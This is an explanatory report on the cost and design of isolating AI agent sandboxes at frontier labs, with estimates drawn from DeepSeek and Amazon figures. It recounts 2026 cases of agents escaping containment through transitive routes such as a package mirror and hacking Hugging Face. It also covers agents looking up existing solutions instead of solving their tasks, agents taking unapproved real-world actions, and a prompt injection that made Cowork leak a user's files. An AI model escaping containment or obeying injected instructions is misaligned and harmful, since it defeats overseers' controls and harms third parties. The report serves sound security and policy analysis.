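# Is air-gapping AI agent sandboxes too expensive for frontier labs?

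## What is an air-gapped sandbox, and what do labs use instead?

An air-gapped sandbox is a closed computer environment where an AI system can run code, with no wired or wireless connection to any outside network. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, use enormous numbers of sandboxes to train and test their systems, and most of the ones they have publicly described have some outside connection. In 2026, AI systems at several organisations got out of their sandboxes and reached the internet or other people's computers. One explanation is that cutting every connection would cost too much at labs' scale. A sandbox has several connections, at least one of which labs cannot remove, so whether this explanation is right depends a good deal on which connection is meant.

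### Agents, rollouts and thousands of sandboxes

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps. It runs a command, reads the output, edits a file and runs the command again, until it finishes the task or runs out of time. Nobody can predict exactly which commands it will write, so labs have it run them on a disposable computer, called a sandbox. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) points out that in computer security a sandbox restricts what an untrusted program may do and which resources it may use, but that AI researchers also use the word for simulators and supervised trials. Air gaps apply to sandboxes in the security sense.

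Labs need sandboxes mainly for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the Chinese lab DeepSeek does this. The model attempts a task inside a sandbox, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A program then scores the rollout, for instance by running tests on the code the model wrote. Finally, the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

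An evaluation follows the same path without the last step, because it is meant to measure the model, not change it. Capability evaluations measure the most a model can do, including dangerous things. OpenAI runs one called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI turns off the filters that block such work in its products, because they would hide the ability it wants to measure. Without those filters, preventing harm depends more on the sandbox.

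Training uses a large batch of rollouts at a time, and each rollout needs its own sandbox. Agents install software and start services that their later steps rely on, so two agents sharing a machine would interfere with each other's work. Each task also needs a sandbox with its own code, library versions and tests, and DeepSeek's containers used 102,171 different task workspaces in a single week. The sandboxes are needed all at once, because no rollout can start until its sandbox is ready. A typical DeepSeek job creates thousands of sandboxes within a short window, and the largest request about 32,000. Half of the sandboxes run for more than 15 minutes, mostly idle while the model generates its next command. A safeguard that adds a second or some memory to each sandbox therefore adds it tens of thousands of times in the largest jobs.

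### The path of one tool call

The model normally runs outside the sandbox, because it needs specialised processors called GPUs and a sandbox is usually part of an ordinary server. Something therefore has to carry messages between the model and the sandbox.

Suppose a model in training at DeepSeek writes a command to run a project's tests. Software on the GPU server recognises the command in the model's text output and sends it to a gateway. DeepSeek trusts the GPU servers but not the sandboxes, so it keeps them on separate networks with this gateway as the only permitted path between them. The sandbox's identifier includes the machine that hosts it, so the gateway can forward the command straight to a control program on that machine. The control program passes it to a small proxy inside the sandbox, which finds or opens a command-line session and runs the tests. The output returns along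 the same path, the software adds it to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. In the newest version, DeepSeek has moved the program that manages this loop off the GPU servers so that an interruption in training no longer destroys a half-finished rollout, but the GPU job must still connect to that program.

Other organisations divide the system in much the same way. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a trusted program make every call to the model; according to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the sandbox holds neither a key to the model nor the address of the service that provides it. Anthropic adopted a similar layout to fix a reliability problem. The first version of Cowork, its agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, and any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude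 across products* reports that engineers then moved the agent's control loop outside the virtual machine and left code execution inside. The company believes this did little to weaken security.

Under the glossary of the US government's Committee on National Security Systems, CNSS (2015), two systems are air-gapped if they have no physical connection and data passes between them only by hand, under human control. If an air gap separated a model from its sandbox, a technician would have to carry every command across and every result back, for thousands of agents at once, which would make training impossible. A strict air gap therefore has to enclose the model and the sandbox together, including the GPU servers. The alternative is to keep one controlled link between the model and the sandbox and close the sandbox's other connections. Such a sandbox may be very well isolated, but it is not air-gapped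 in the strict sense, and its safety depends partly on what the GPU servers connect to.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote with security staff from several frontier labs, calls for a network with no external connections. This network would hold model training, internal model use, and confined environments for experiments that AI models run. The most sensitive models would sit in tighter enclosures inside it, with a hardware limit on how much data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues call both the network and the inner enclosures air-gapped, although code and requests enter and leave the inner enclosures over a network link, which the CNSS definition does not allow.

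People often use "air gap" this loosely. The trade publication TechTarget even includes "logical" air gaps, in which two systems share a network and are separated only by measures such as encryption and access rules. A demand that labs air-gap their sandboxes could therefore mean almost anything from adding a firewall rule to constructing a new building, and the cost would vary accordingly.

### Five arrangements, from open to sealed

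In practice, labs choose how much outbound access to give a sandbox, meaning how freely it can send requests to outside systems. They also have to find any indirect routes to the internet through other services the sandbox is allowed to use.

Open internet access is the weakest form of isolation. The agent can browse, download libraries, post on websites, and send requests to strangers' servers. A team can allow this by accident. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), generates sandboxes with no network by default. But a team that supplies its own configuration replaces that default, and AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that the underlying container software then provides outbound access unless the team turns it off. Even when the internet is open, an operator can still protect its own network. METR's system, for example, blocks every sandbox from reaching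 the internal addresses of its cloud network and other agents' sandboxes.

An allowlist permits outbound access only to named destinations. DeepSeek sets one for each sandbox, so a task can be allowed to reach the public index of Python libraries but not the one for JavaScript, and it can change the rules between stages of a task. An agent can still use the permitted sites in ways the operator may not have intended. Huang and colleagues found agents using package services to look for existing solutions to problems they were supposed to solve themselves. An agent can also send data out through an index that accepts uploads. METR offers a proxy that by default blocks most requests except those to read data, but it cautions that even the address of a requested page can carry information.

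Anthropic learned from an outside report on Cowork that an agent can leak data through an approved address. Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's own service, since the product cannot work without it. Hidden instructions in a file led the agent to send a user's documents through that service to someone else's account. Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as granting access to everything the destination can do.

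A lab can also remove direct internet access and leave an internal service that fetches things for the sandbox. The usual example is a package mirror, an internal copy of public software libraries that agents can install from. OpenAI's research environment worked this way before July 2026. Agents could install packages from a mirror and, for some workloads, read cached web pages, but they were not supposed to open their own connections.

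The weakness is that the service has outbound access even though the sandbox has none. An agent that can influence what the service requests can reach the internet indirectly, and agents at OpenAI did get out through the package mirror in 2026. In its report on the incident, OpenAI calls such routes "transitive" and also finds them in cloud infrastructure and private network links. A shared service can also connect sandboxes, because one agent can find what another has left there. So this arrangement ranks above an allowlist only if the service is well built. An allowlist of two sites behind a strict proxy could easily be safer than a large internal service with many functions and a forgotten flaw.

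In an offline environment, web pages, packages and services are stored copies or imitations, and the sandbox cannot connect to anything outside the environment. Under METR's strict setting, a sandbox can reach only internet hosts that the operator has named, and some of these sandboxes have no network card, physical or virtual. The agent can still run code, use preinstalled libraries, and interact with other machines in the exercise, such as a practice target in a cybersecurity test.

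Switching off a container's network leaves some routes open. Tool calls must still get in and results must still get out, so the channel that carries them remains. METR's trusted program, for example, can reach a container whose network is switched off. Tools that work outside the sandbox, such as web search in AISI's example, also keep whatever access they had. Finally, a flaw in the software between the sandbox and its host, the machine it runs on, could let the agent escape onto the host, which generally has its own network connections.

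Physically separate machines deal with that problem, because the host has no outside network to join either. The agent can do only work that needs no outside connection. If it breaks out of its sandbox, it may reach other machines on the isolated network, including the servers that run the model, unless further barriers stop it. People must hand-carry anything that enters or leaves that network, and they can bring in something harmful without knowing it. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all incoming data in a staging area for automated checks and human review, but they concede that no current method reliably detects hostile content from a sophisticated adversary. They also allow the network to span several sites over encrypted lines, but ask whether such lines can withstand a state's intelligence service at all.

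They set 2028 or 2029 as the target date for labs to be able to work at this level. None of the sandboxes that DeepSeek, OpenAI, METR or Anthropic describe for their agents comes close to it. These sandboxes use the other four arrangements, often several at once, because operators set the rules for each task.

### Isolating code from its host

Many sandboxes share one physical machine, so they must be isolated from it and from each other. A container does this with little overhead. It gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. Any kernel flaw an agent finds from inside a container is therefore also a flaw in the host's kernel. Agents can also trigger kernel flaws by accident. One DeepSeek agent set off a bug that crashed the kernel while it was searching through every file it could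 see. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that code inside a microVM cannot access the host's processes or files beyond a defined boundary.

MicroVMs start more slowly and use more memory than containers, so DeepSeek runs ordinary programming tasks in containers and keeps microVMs for work such as security exercises. It also places its containers inside larger virtual machines, which adds a second layer of isolation. For the code that its chat service runs, Anthropic uses an option between a plain container and a microVM: a container under gVisor. gVisor is a program that handles most of the container's kernel requests in place of the host's kernel, which exposes less of that kernel to attack.

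These measures protect the host but do not determine what the sandbox can reach over a network. A microVM with open internet access protects the machine it runs on but no others. If a plain container has no network access, the agent cannot contact outside systems, but only one kernel separates it from the host. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools a model has and whether it can execute code. Host isolation stops the model from escaping to, or damaging, the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls how it interacts with external systems, including the internet. The toolkit, which AISI released in August 2025, includes add-ons ranging from simple containers to full virtual machines for high-risk evaluations, and teams choose the level of isolation for each evaluation.

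METR likewise has separate settings for the network and the kernel boundary, and at its standard level a sandbox may have no kernel boundary unless someone requests one. OpenAI's repairs after July 2026 follow the same division. High-risk code must now run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, two independent layers of controls restrict the network, and engineers are isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services that could let code bypass those controls. Anthropic's experience suggests that problems tend to arise in the network controls. It reports that the virtual machines and gVisor have been dependable across its products, but the custom proxy that enforced the allowlist failed. A lab could pay to run every agent in a microVM and still leave a route to the internet through a package mirror.

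### Keeping agents in and keeping thieves out

The term "air gap" also comes up in an older debate about theft. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored as files, and anyone who copies them has the model. Thiergart and colleagues plan defenses against state operations with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and budgets of up to $1 billion. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses a similar threat and proposes strictly partitioned data centers with data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction.

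These defences surround the model, and some of them would do little about an agent in a sandbox. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware limit on outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than anything else that has to leave. Stealing the weights would then take too long to be worth trying. But an agent can do harm outside while sending very little data, since a request that logs in to a stranger's server is tiny. The sandbox usually holds no weights, so a lab can guard the weights closely and leave the sandbox fairly open. DeepSeek's layout is somewhat like this. The only path between the GPU servers and the sandboxes is guarded, while the sandboxes can reach whatever external networks their allowlists permit.

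The two aims overlap. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, among the threats, and expect defences against states to help against these models too. But their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models. Its measures include shielded rooms, vetted staff and tamper-resistant chips, so an estimate of their total cost would be of very little use in working out the cost of keeping an agent off the internet.

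## Who says isolation costs too much, and what is the argument?

No frontier lab appears to have said publicly that it cannot afford to air-gap its sandboxes. Most of the people who cite cost are critics of the labs, and at least one of them wants air gaps.

The clearest version of the argument comes from an August 2026 TechCrunch article, which Red Sky Alliance republished as *Are AI Tests, Safety Risks?*. Stella Biderman runs EleutherAI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, and Andrew Yoon is head of research at CivAI, another non-profit. Both argue that companies already know how to build more secure test environments, but that doing so can be expensive and cumbersome, and companies have little incentive to invest until something goes wrong. Biderman thinks companies are "not willing to extend the resources that are required" and probably won't until someone forces them. She still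 thinks anyone who builds such models should do it on an air-gapped network.

OpenAI has come closest to making the argument itself. In August 2026, weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards for research had taken substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no total in dollars or staff, but it mentions a two-week pause in some of its training and estimates what its monitoring costs. The new standards include stronger sandboxes and layered network controls, but not an air gap.

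OpenAI's account may overstate what isolation costs, although a full air gap might cost more than the changes OpenAI made. OpenAI was changing systems in a hurry while researchers were using them, which is usually expensive. It also had a reason to stress how much it was giving up to fix the problem, because its agents had just hacked a third party.

### The argument, step by step

Neither the critics nor OpenAI set the argument out in full, but it would go something like this:

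1. Labs need thousands of sandboxes at once, and much of the work in them uses packages, web pages or services from outside.
2. To cut these sandboxes off, a lab would have to buy extra machines and software, take engineers off other work, delay research, and accept less realistic training and tests.
3. Those costs add up to more than a lab is able or willing to pay.
4. A lab that does not pay for isolation leaves some outbound access in place.
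5. Therefore, cost explains why agents found routes to the internet in 2026.

The first two steps are fairly safe to accept. The third depends on whether labs are unable to pay for isolation or merely unwilling. Criticism will not change what they do if they are unable to pay, but a law or a bad enough accident might if they are unwilling. Biderman seems to mean that labs are unwilling, given her remark about force. Refusing to pay could even be in a lab's own interest, since other companies bear some of the damage from an escape.

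The fourth step also doesn't establish the conclusion. A lab might face high costs and still have left a route open for another reason, such as not noticing it. Cost explains the open route only if someone at the lab knew about it and left it open, or decided not to look for such routes, to save money or time. Internal records of that decision would be much better evidence than any price estimate, which can only show that the motive was plausible.

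### Four different costs

Machines and software are the easiest part to price. The bill would include extra memory for microVMs, storage for package mirrors and, under a strict air gap, separate GPU servers. Much of this grows with the number of sandboxes. DeepSeek's largest request, about 32,000 sandboxes, would cost $320 more per hour if isolation added one cent to each sandbox-hour, and $32,000 more if it added a dollar. One could test this part of the argument by pricing a sandbox with and without isolation and comparing the difference with the cost of the GPUs for the same training run. A large share would support the argument, while one or two percent would refute this part of it, at least for arrangements that don't need a separate data centre.

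General complaints about the price of testing are weaker evidence that isolation costs too much. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that good tests of models' security skills are becoming too expensive to build, but the reason is that bigger tests use more computing power, which a lab pays for with or without isolation.

The engineering time needed to isolate sandboxes depends more on how many different systems the sandboxes rely on than on how many sandboxes a lab runs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely restart. On 18 August, a significant number were still waiting for engineers to move and upgrade them. Staffing records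 would show how much engineering time this takes. The work is minor for a large lab if a small team can isolate most workloads in a month or two, but not if it takes most of the infrastructure engineers a year.

Isolation can also slow engineers down. People discussing online how to protect AI companies' secrets from theft often object that air-gapped networks are annoying to work on. Working from home becomes difficult, and staff cannot use another company's AI coding tools unless that company agrees to install a copy inside the network. People who favour air gaps reply that militaries have developed software this way for years, and that labs should start early. A lab with time can try opening a second secure office near its employees' homes, whereas one that starts in an emergency will probably just ban home working. This objection mostly applies to networks that staff work inside. A lab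 that only isolates its sandboxes can leave its engineers' laptops online, although under a strict air gap anyone who maintains the GPU servers would have to do so from inside.

Besides salaries, isolation may cost labs money by delaying research, which can leave GPUs idle and push back a model's release. At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI technical staff said the company was slowing down testing while it upgraded its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But OpenAI was also extending its monitoring and demanding stronger evidence that its models were aligned, so isolation probably accounts for only part of the delay. Measuring that part would require knowing how long each workload waited for a new sandbox and whether it ran more slowly afterwards. The wait for a sandbox happens only once, and a lab that built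 isolated sandboxes from the start might avoid most of it. If isolation also slowed down every later run, the cost argument would be much stronger.

Lost realism is harder to express in money. TechCrunch warns that researchers who lock a model down too tightly during a test might miss a dangerous capability and then release the model. AISI deliberately gives some models internet access, though it told TechCrunch that it was reviewing the balance after agents in its tests took unapproved real-world actions. Training could suffer too, since an agent that has only seen stored web pages may do worse on live ones. Researchers could measure this by running the same model on the same tasks with and without a live connection. Much lower scores offline would support the argument. The effect probably varies by task, because an agent may well need the internet for web research but does not obviously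 need it to break into a practice machine.

Adding up all four costs at their worst would overstate the total, because a lab can reduce one by accepting more of another. For example, a lab that spends more engineering time on a convincing imitation of the internet loses less realism. Isolation also brings a saving that neither OpenAI's statement nor the TechCrunch article mentions. Anthropic points out that an operator can supervise a tightly confined agent less closely. The company provides a ready-made container for Claude Code, its programming agent, so that the agent can run without a person approving each action.

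### The case for air gaps anyway

Some security specialists think labs need air gaps whatever they cost. Alspach (2026) interviewed several of them in July for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, an article in the trade publication CRN. "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump," said Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture. He reasons that agents will look for a vulnerability in each layer of containment and use it to reach the next. Andrew Scott of Todyl, a security vendor, said labs should "definitely" consider a true air gap, and that safe testing is part of the responsibility of developing models that can hack.

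Alspach describes one possible design that runs the models on dedicated equipment with no physical connection to the internet or other systems. This is close to a strict air gap, and so near the expensive end of the range. Neither Sidhu nor Scott discusses the price in the article, and both work for companies that sell security services or products. A third interviewee, Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology, recommended his own company's test centre. He does not claim that it is air-gapped, but evaluators may be able to rent some isolation from a centre like this instead of building it.

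In October 2026, more than 400 scientists made a similar demand in an open letter. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's AI models. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) quotes their central request for "strong sandboxing mechanisms including airgapping (disconnecting from the internet)" to contain "cyber-capable AI models". The scientists also want more research on safety and containment. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, adds that they propose an international body to standardise containment practices and track failures. Organisations would report every security incident involving a containment failure to this body, and the reports would eventually become public.

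The bracketed words show that the signatories use "airgapping" loosely. A lab could arguably meet their request with an offline environment that has a controlled link to the model but no indirect path to the internet. That should cost far less than the separate equipment in Alspach's article.

News reports differ on how long the restriction would last. Landymore (2026) wrote in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control* that AI systems would stay offline until "they're proven safe". Kervin (2026) wrote in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* that the scientists want hacking-capable models cut off "by default". The letter's sentence on air-gapping uses neither phrase, only "in the short term", and gives no end date or test that a model could pass to regain access. The duration matters to a lab estimating the cost, because a few months offline would require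 a very different budget from a permanent ban.

The request also covers fewer systems than the cost argument does. Much of the expense comes from the number of sandboxes used in ordinary training, whereas the signatories and the CRN experts are worried about models that can hack. A lab could air-gap a few dangerous tests and leave its routine programming tasks on an allowlist. This compromise gets harder to maintain as general-purpose models become better at hacking. OpenAI decided in August that its Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability, and began requiring its strictest safeguards for all Astra workloads, including those unrelated to hacking. If every new flagship model counts as cyber-capable, the letter covers most of a lab's frontier training.

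Other critics doubt that cost was the reason. Alderson, a blogger who had written in January 2026 about the problems of sandboxing agents, blames the labs' attitude to security. He argues that AI researchers are used to safeguards that work most of the time, while security engineers expect the fix for a known hole to work every time. He believes that any security specialist would have rejected OpenAI's sandbox design at review, and he questions whether the labs listen to them. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) also describes the failures as avoidable mistakes, citing a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluator that left models with internet access.

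Yoon's comments on that evaluator, a company called Irregular, fit poorly with the cost argument. He sees "very severe corner cutting", but he also told TechCrunch that a meeting to go through a checklist would have caught the problem. A source familiar with the matter disputed the criticism, saying that Irregular continuously reviews and tests its environments and consults outsiders. But if Yoon is right about the checklist, skipping such a meeting would have saved Irregular a little time and almost no money, so cost cannot explain that failure.

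### Time as the real price

The argument that isolation costs too much is most persuasive when it is about engineers' time. A rich lab can buy more servers, but it has only so many engineers who understand both its training systems and its security, and new ones take months to hire and train. While those engineers work on isolation, they aren't improving the next model. A lab could therefore easily afford isolation and still fall behind a rival that skipped it.

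There are signs of this pressure. Some outside testers told Axios in July that they were getting days instead of weeks to study models before release. A source familiar with Irregular's work told TechCrunch that more capable models need more complex evaluations, and that testers often have to run these quickly and at greater scale, which makes mistakes more likely. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* estimates that robust containment will likely take years to develop, while AI capabilities advance much faster. If so, a lab that waited for robust containment before training its next model could fall too far behind to compete.

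This reasoning explains why a lab might skimp on isolation when it acts alone. It is a much weaker objection to a rule that binds every lab, because each would lose time but none would necessarily fall behind the others. Yoon draws roughly this conclusion, calling for regulation of training and testing inside the labs because competition pushes safety standards down. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also asked for "stronger, shared standards" for evaluation environments. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that companies want the option of slowing down at some point with a third party's support. Labs under a common rule could still fall behind rivals in countries that did not adopt it.

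The time a lab would lose also depends on the measure. Replacing every shared service that has outbound access could take months, and a lab in a race has an obvious motive to put that off. Blocking outbound traffic unless it has been approved is a much smaller job, yet Alderson notes that Anthropic listed this among its improvements only in August 2026. Changing the setting might take minutes, but finding and fixing the legitimate work it interrupts could take much longer.

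## What do the machines and software for isolated sandboxes cost?

Running a system that serves 3 million sandboxes a day costs roughly $10 million to $21.5 million a year at cloud prices, or one to two cents per sandbox. Blocking the sandboxes' outbound traffic adds little to that cost. Giving every agent its own virtual machine could add tens of millions of dollars, and sealing the GPUs in with the sandboxes could add hundreds of millions. These estimates start from DSec, DeepSeek's sandbox platform, because Huang and colleagues report its size.

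One unit of DSec has nearly 160 servers, with about 30,000 processor cores and 250 terabytes of memory in total. On a typical day it serves about 3 million sandboxes. As many as 380,000 exist at once, and the unit can create more than 5,000 a second. DeepSeek runs several of these units on one shared storage system.

### How DeepSeek separates its sandboxes

A request for a new sandbox starts on a GPU server and passes through the single gateway to the sandbox network. An access service checks that the sender has permission and quota. A scheduler then samples a few healthy servers and picks the least loaded. A control program on that server checks that there is room, prepares the disk, installs the sandbox's network rules and starts the sandbox.

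A small program in the server's kernel enforces the network rules by checking the address, port and protocol of each piece of traffic against the sandbox's allowlist. None of this needs special hardware. The gateway keeps no record of individual sandboxes, so DeepSeek can run more copies of it as traffic grows.

DSec is still not fully isolated, since allowlists can include outside sites. Part of the platform also runs in the cloud, because DSec sends some new sandboxes to rented virtual machines when DeepSeek's own servers pass 80 percent utilisation. But DeepSeek has already paid for the separate network, gateway and filters. To cut off a task's remaining outside access, it would mostly have to shorten an allowlist and supply stored copies of whatever the task needs.

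### One or two cents a sandbox

DeepSeek does not publish what it pays for its servers, most of which it owns, so this estimate uses a cloud price instead. The test servers that Huang and colleagues describe have 192 cores and 1.5 terabytes of memory. Multiplying those figures by 160 gives almost exactly the published totals for a unit, so the production servers are probably the same size. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out a closely matching server. Holori's price-comparison page *AWS r8a.48xlarge Price* listed it in April 2026 at $15.34 an hour on demand, with discounts for customers who commit for longer.

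The hourly price times 160 servers and 8,760 hours gives the yearly cost. One day's cost divided by 3 million gives the cost per sandbox.

| Payment plan | Per server-hour | Per core-hour | One unit for a year | Per sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | $15.34 | 8.0 cents | $21.5 million | 2.0 cents |
| One-year commitment | $10.15 | 5.3 cents | $14.2 million | 1.3 cents |
| Three-year commitment | $6.96 | 3.6 cents | $9.8 million | 0.9 cents |

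A round five cents per core-hour, which is easier to remember, comes to about $13 million a year and 1.2 cents a sandbox.

These prices are per physical core. Cloud companies sell "vCPUs", and on this AMD model a vCPU is a whole core. On many other machines it is one of two threads that share a core, so anyone who repeats the calculation with a price per thread has to double it to get the price per core.

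The estimate leaves out storage servers, network equipment and staff. Storage is probably a small addition, since DeepSeek says tens of storage servers support a cluster with hundreds of thousands of cores. The price per sandbox is low mainly because agents spend so much time waiting for the model. About 90 percent of DeepSeek's sandboxes use no more than 5 percent of their requested processor capacity on average, so the company promises the same cores to many sandboxes at once.

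Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, estimate that the sandboxes for Amazon's training runs cost 1.7 to 4.0 percent as much as the GPUs, depending on whether they divide a server's price by processor or by memory. They used AWS list prices of $160.65 an hour for a server with eight B200 GPUs and $4.75 for an ordinary server with 96 vCPUs. The sandbox service they describe created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 runs over two weeks in October. Those runs used about 21,400 GPU-hours, worth about $430,000 at the list price. If the same percentages held for all 122 runs, the sandboxes cost between $7,000 and $17,000.

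Even a wasteful sandbox system is cheap compared with the GPUs it serves. Amazon keeps this cost low without DeepSeek's dense packing. It reserves the full memory and processor share that each sandbox requests, although a sample of its sandboxes used only about 2 percent of that memory.

### What blocking the network adds

Amazon has trained coding agents in sandboxes that blocked all outgoing traffic except replies to incoming connections. It did this for every sandbox in two of its four groups of runs, about 2.8 million sandboxes in total. The model was much smaller than a frontier model, and the tasks were all repairs to existing software, which suit an offline sandbox. Still, this was production training at a scale where a high cost per sandbox would have been noticeable.

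Yan and colleagues found that creating a single sandbox took a median of 2.2 seconds without network rules and 3.7 seconds with two sets of rules, one for outgoing traffic and one for incoming. An extra 1.5 seconds for each of the 3.1 million sandboxes adds up to about 1,300 hours. A typical Amazon sandbox costs roughly 20 cents an hour at list price, so those hours cost under $300.

Delays to the GPUs could cost far more. The researchers traced 3,734 training steps and found that obtaining sandboxes for agents took at most 0.9 percent of the time. Amazon grades each attempt in another, fresh sandbox, and obtaining that one took 4.5 to 6.8 percent of the time, with a typical wait of about six seconds. If the network rules caused 1.5 of those seconds, they slowed training by one to two percent. That estimate is probably too high, because the 1.5 seconds covers both sets of rules. The delay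 also depends on how Amazon installs the rules, which is by running two small set-up programs before each sandbox starts. DeepSeek's sandboxes already have a filter when they start, so a stricter allowlist should add almost no delay.

A lab could reduce the delay by creating sandboxes before it needs them. Amazon tried this for grading and cut the typical wait to about a tenth of a second. But the idle sandboxes more than doubled the processor time it had to reserve, and training did not clearly speed up, so Amazon went back to creating them on demand.

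The rules also need checking. Six of Amazon's sandboxes labeled as having no outbound access could reach the internet because the software that created them had never installed the rules. Amazon changed the software so that it applies the label only if it also installs the rules. Blocking traffic can also break legitimate work. When the team ran the official solutions to 500 programming tasks, 11 received a different verdict with outbound traffic blocked. Finding such tasks takes an engineer's time but hardly any computing power.

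### Giving every agent its own virtual machine

A lab that also wants to protect the host can run each agent in a microVM, but the main drawback is that microVMs use more memory. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers on one server, or at least 800 microVMs. If a lab's container servers were full, moving everything to microVMs might take up to four times as many servers. At four times as many, a unit the size of DSec would need 640 servers, which would cost $39 million to $86 million a year, or about four to eight cents a sandbox.

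This is a rough upper figure. DSec's servers are not all full. Its peak of 380,000 sandboxes on 160 servers averages about 2,400 each. At 800 microVMs per server, the same peak would need 475 servers, about three times the present number. Some of DSec's sandboxes are already microVMs, about a fifth in one of DeepSeek's samples, and would need no extra room. DeepSeek also tends to use microVMs for heavier jobs, so part of the difference in density comes from the tasks. On one server DeepSeek observed for a day, the peaks were 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs, a ratio of only two to one.

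The figure could also be too low for a lab with less experience. A microVM tends to keep its own copy of files that the host has already loaded, and to keep memory it no longer uses. DeepSeek had to work around both problems. In one test, letting microVMs share one copy of common files cut peak memory use by 40 percent. Without such work, a lab might fit far fewer than 800 microVMs on a server.

Amazon would probably face a smaller cost increase than DeepSeek. Its sandboxes already reserve all the memory they request, so microVMs of the same size would not take up much more. Even if its sandbox costs did quadruple, they would rise from 1.7–4.0 percent of GPU costs to 7–16 percent. That increase would be noticeable but probably affordable for a company already paying for the GPUs.

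MicroVMs need either a bare-metal server, which the customer rents whole without the cloud company's virtualisation layer, or a machine that allows one virtual machine to run inside another. Bare metal does not seem to cost more. Holori's *AWS r7a.metal-48xl Price* lists a bare-metal server with the same number of cores and memory, but a processor one generation older, at $14.61 an hour in August 2026.

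Stronger isolation can also make sandboxes slower to start and to use. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut et al., 2026) compared identical coding work on plain containers, containers under a cluster manager, a commercial sandbox service and cloud virtual machines, repeating each test 100 times. On a trivial task, the slowest option took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. On a realistic task that involved fetching a code repository and running its tests, the virtual machine took only about 1.9 times as long as the commercial service.

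Over a rollout of 150 actions, the slowest option spent 42.5 seconds on sandbox operations and the fastest spent 23.4. Across a million rollouts, the difference adds up to 5,316 machine-hours, which would cost about $1,100 at Amazon's price of 20 cents an hour, or a tenth of a cent per rollout. The researchers, who work for the sandbox vendor Daytona, present the difference as a large training cost. The extra 19 seconds matter more if GPUs sit idle during them, but they are only about 2 percent of the roughly 17 minutes that DeepSeek's typical sandbox exists.

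Agents that operate websites and desktop programs may be a harder case, because each one needs a whole set of running applications. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lets these agents share running applications while keeping each agent's files and data separate. With eight environments running at once, sharing cut memory per environment by a factor of up to 9.2 compared with giving each its own container, and increased the number of rollouts completed in a given time by a factor of up to 6.2. A lab that runs every agent in its own virtual machine gives up savings of this kind.

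At least one smaller developer has decided that microVMs are worth the money. InfiX AI, which advertises the low cost of its training, reports in *InfiX-V1* (2026) that it ran each reinforcement learning task in a separate microVM. It kept the sandboxes and the GPUs on separate networks, with a relay between them, much as DeepSeek does. It created more than 100,000 sandboxes over the whole project, but one DSec unit creates that many in about 50 minutes, so InfiX AI's experience is weak evidence of what it costs to handle DeepSeek's peaks.

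A lab with the money might still have to wait for the servers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that large blocks of AWS capacity are mostly sold out through 2027, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Amazon holds some machines back for customers who rent by the hour, but users report difficulty getting even ordinary machines. In August, 董's *Agentic AI新趋势*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, relayed a report that AWS's own engineers were waiting days for servers they used to get in hours. AWS replied that it could still meet the vast majority of demand. An extra 480 servers is a modest order for a frontier lab, but the lab might not be able to get them within weeks of an escape.

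### A second virtual machine between the agent and the network

A microVM protects its host, but the software that enforces the network rules often runs on that same host, so an agent that escaped could switch the rules off. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent this by pairing each agent's virtual machine with a second one. The agent's machine has no usable network connection or disk of its own, so it has to send every request to the second machine, which checks the request against the operator's policy, adds any password it needs, carries it out and records it. The processor and its firmware isolate each machine's private memory from the other machine and from the host. An agent that took complete control of its own virtual machine would still be subject to the same policy.

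The researchers, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, tested a prototype on a small development board. They chose 12 tasks from an existing benchmark: four that mainly used the disk, four that needed memory and computing power, and four that relied on the network. The agent program OpenClaw, using an OpenAI model over the internet, attempted each task six times with Airlock and six times without it.

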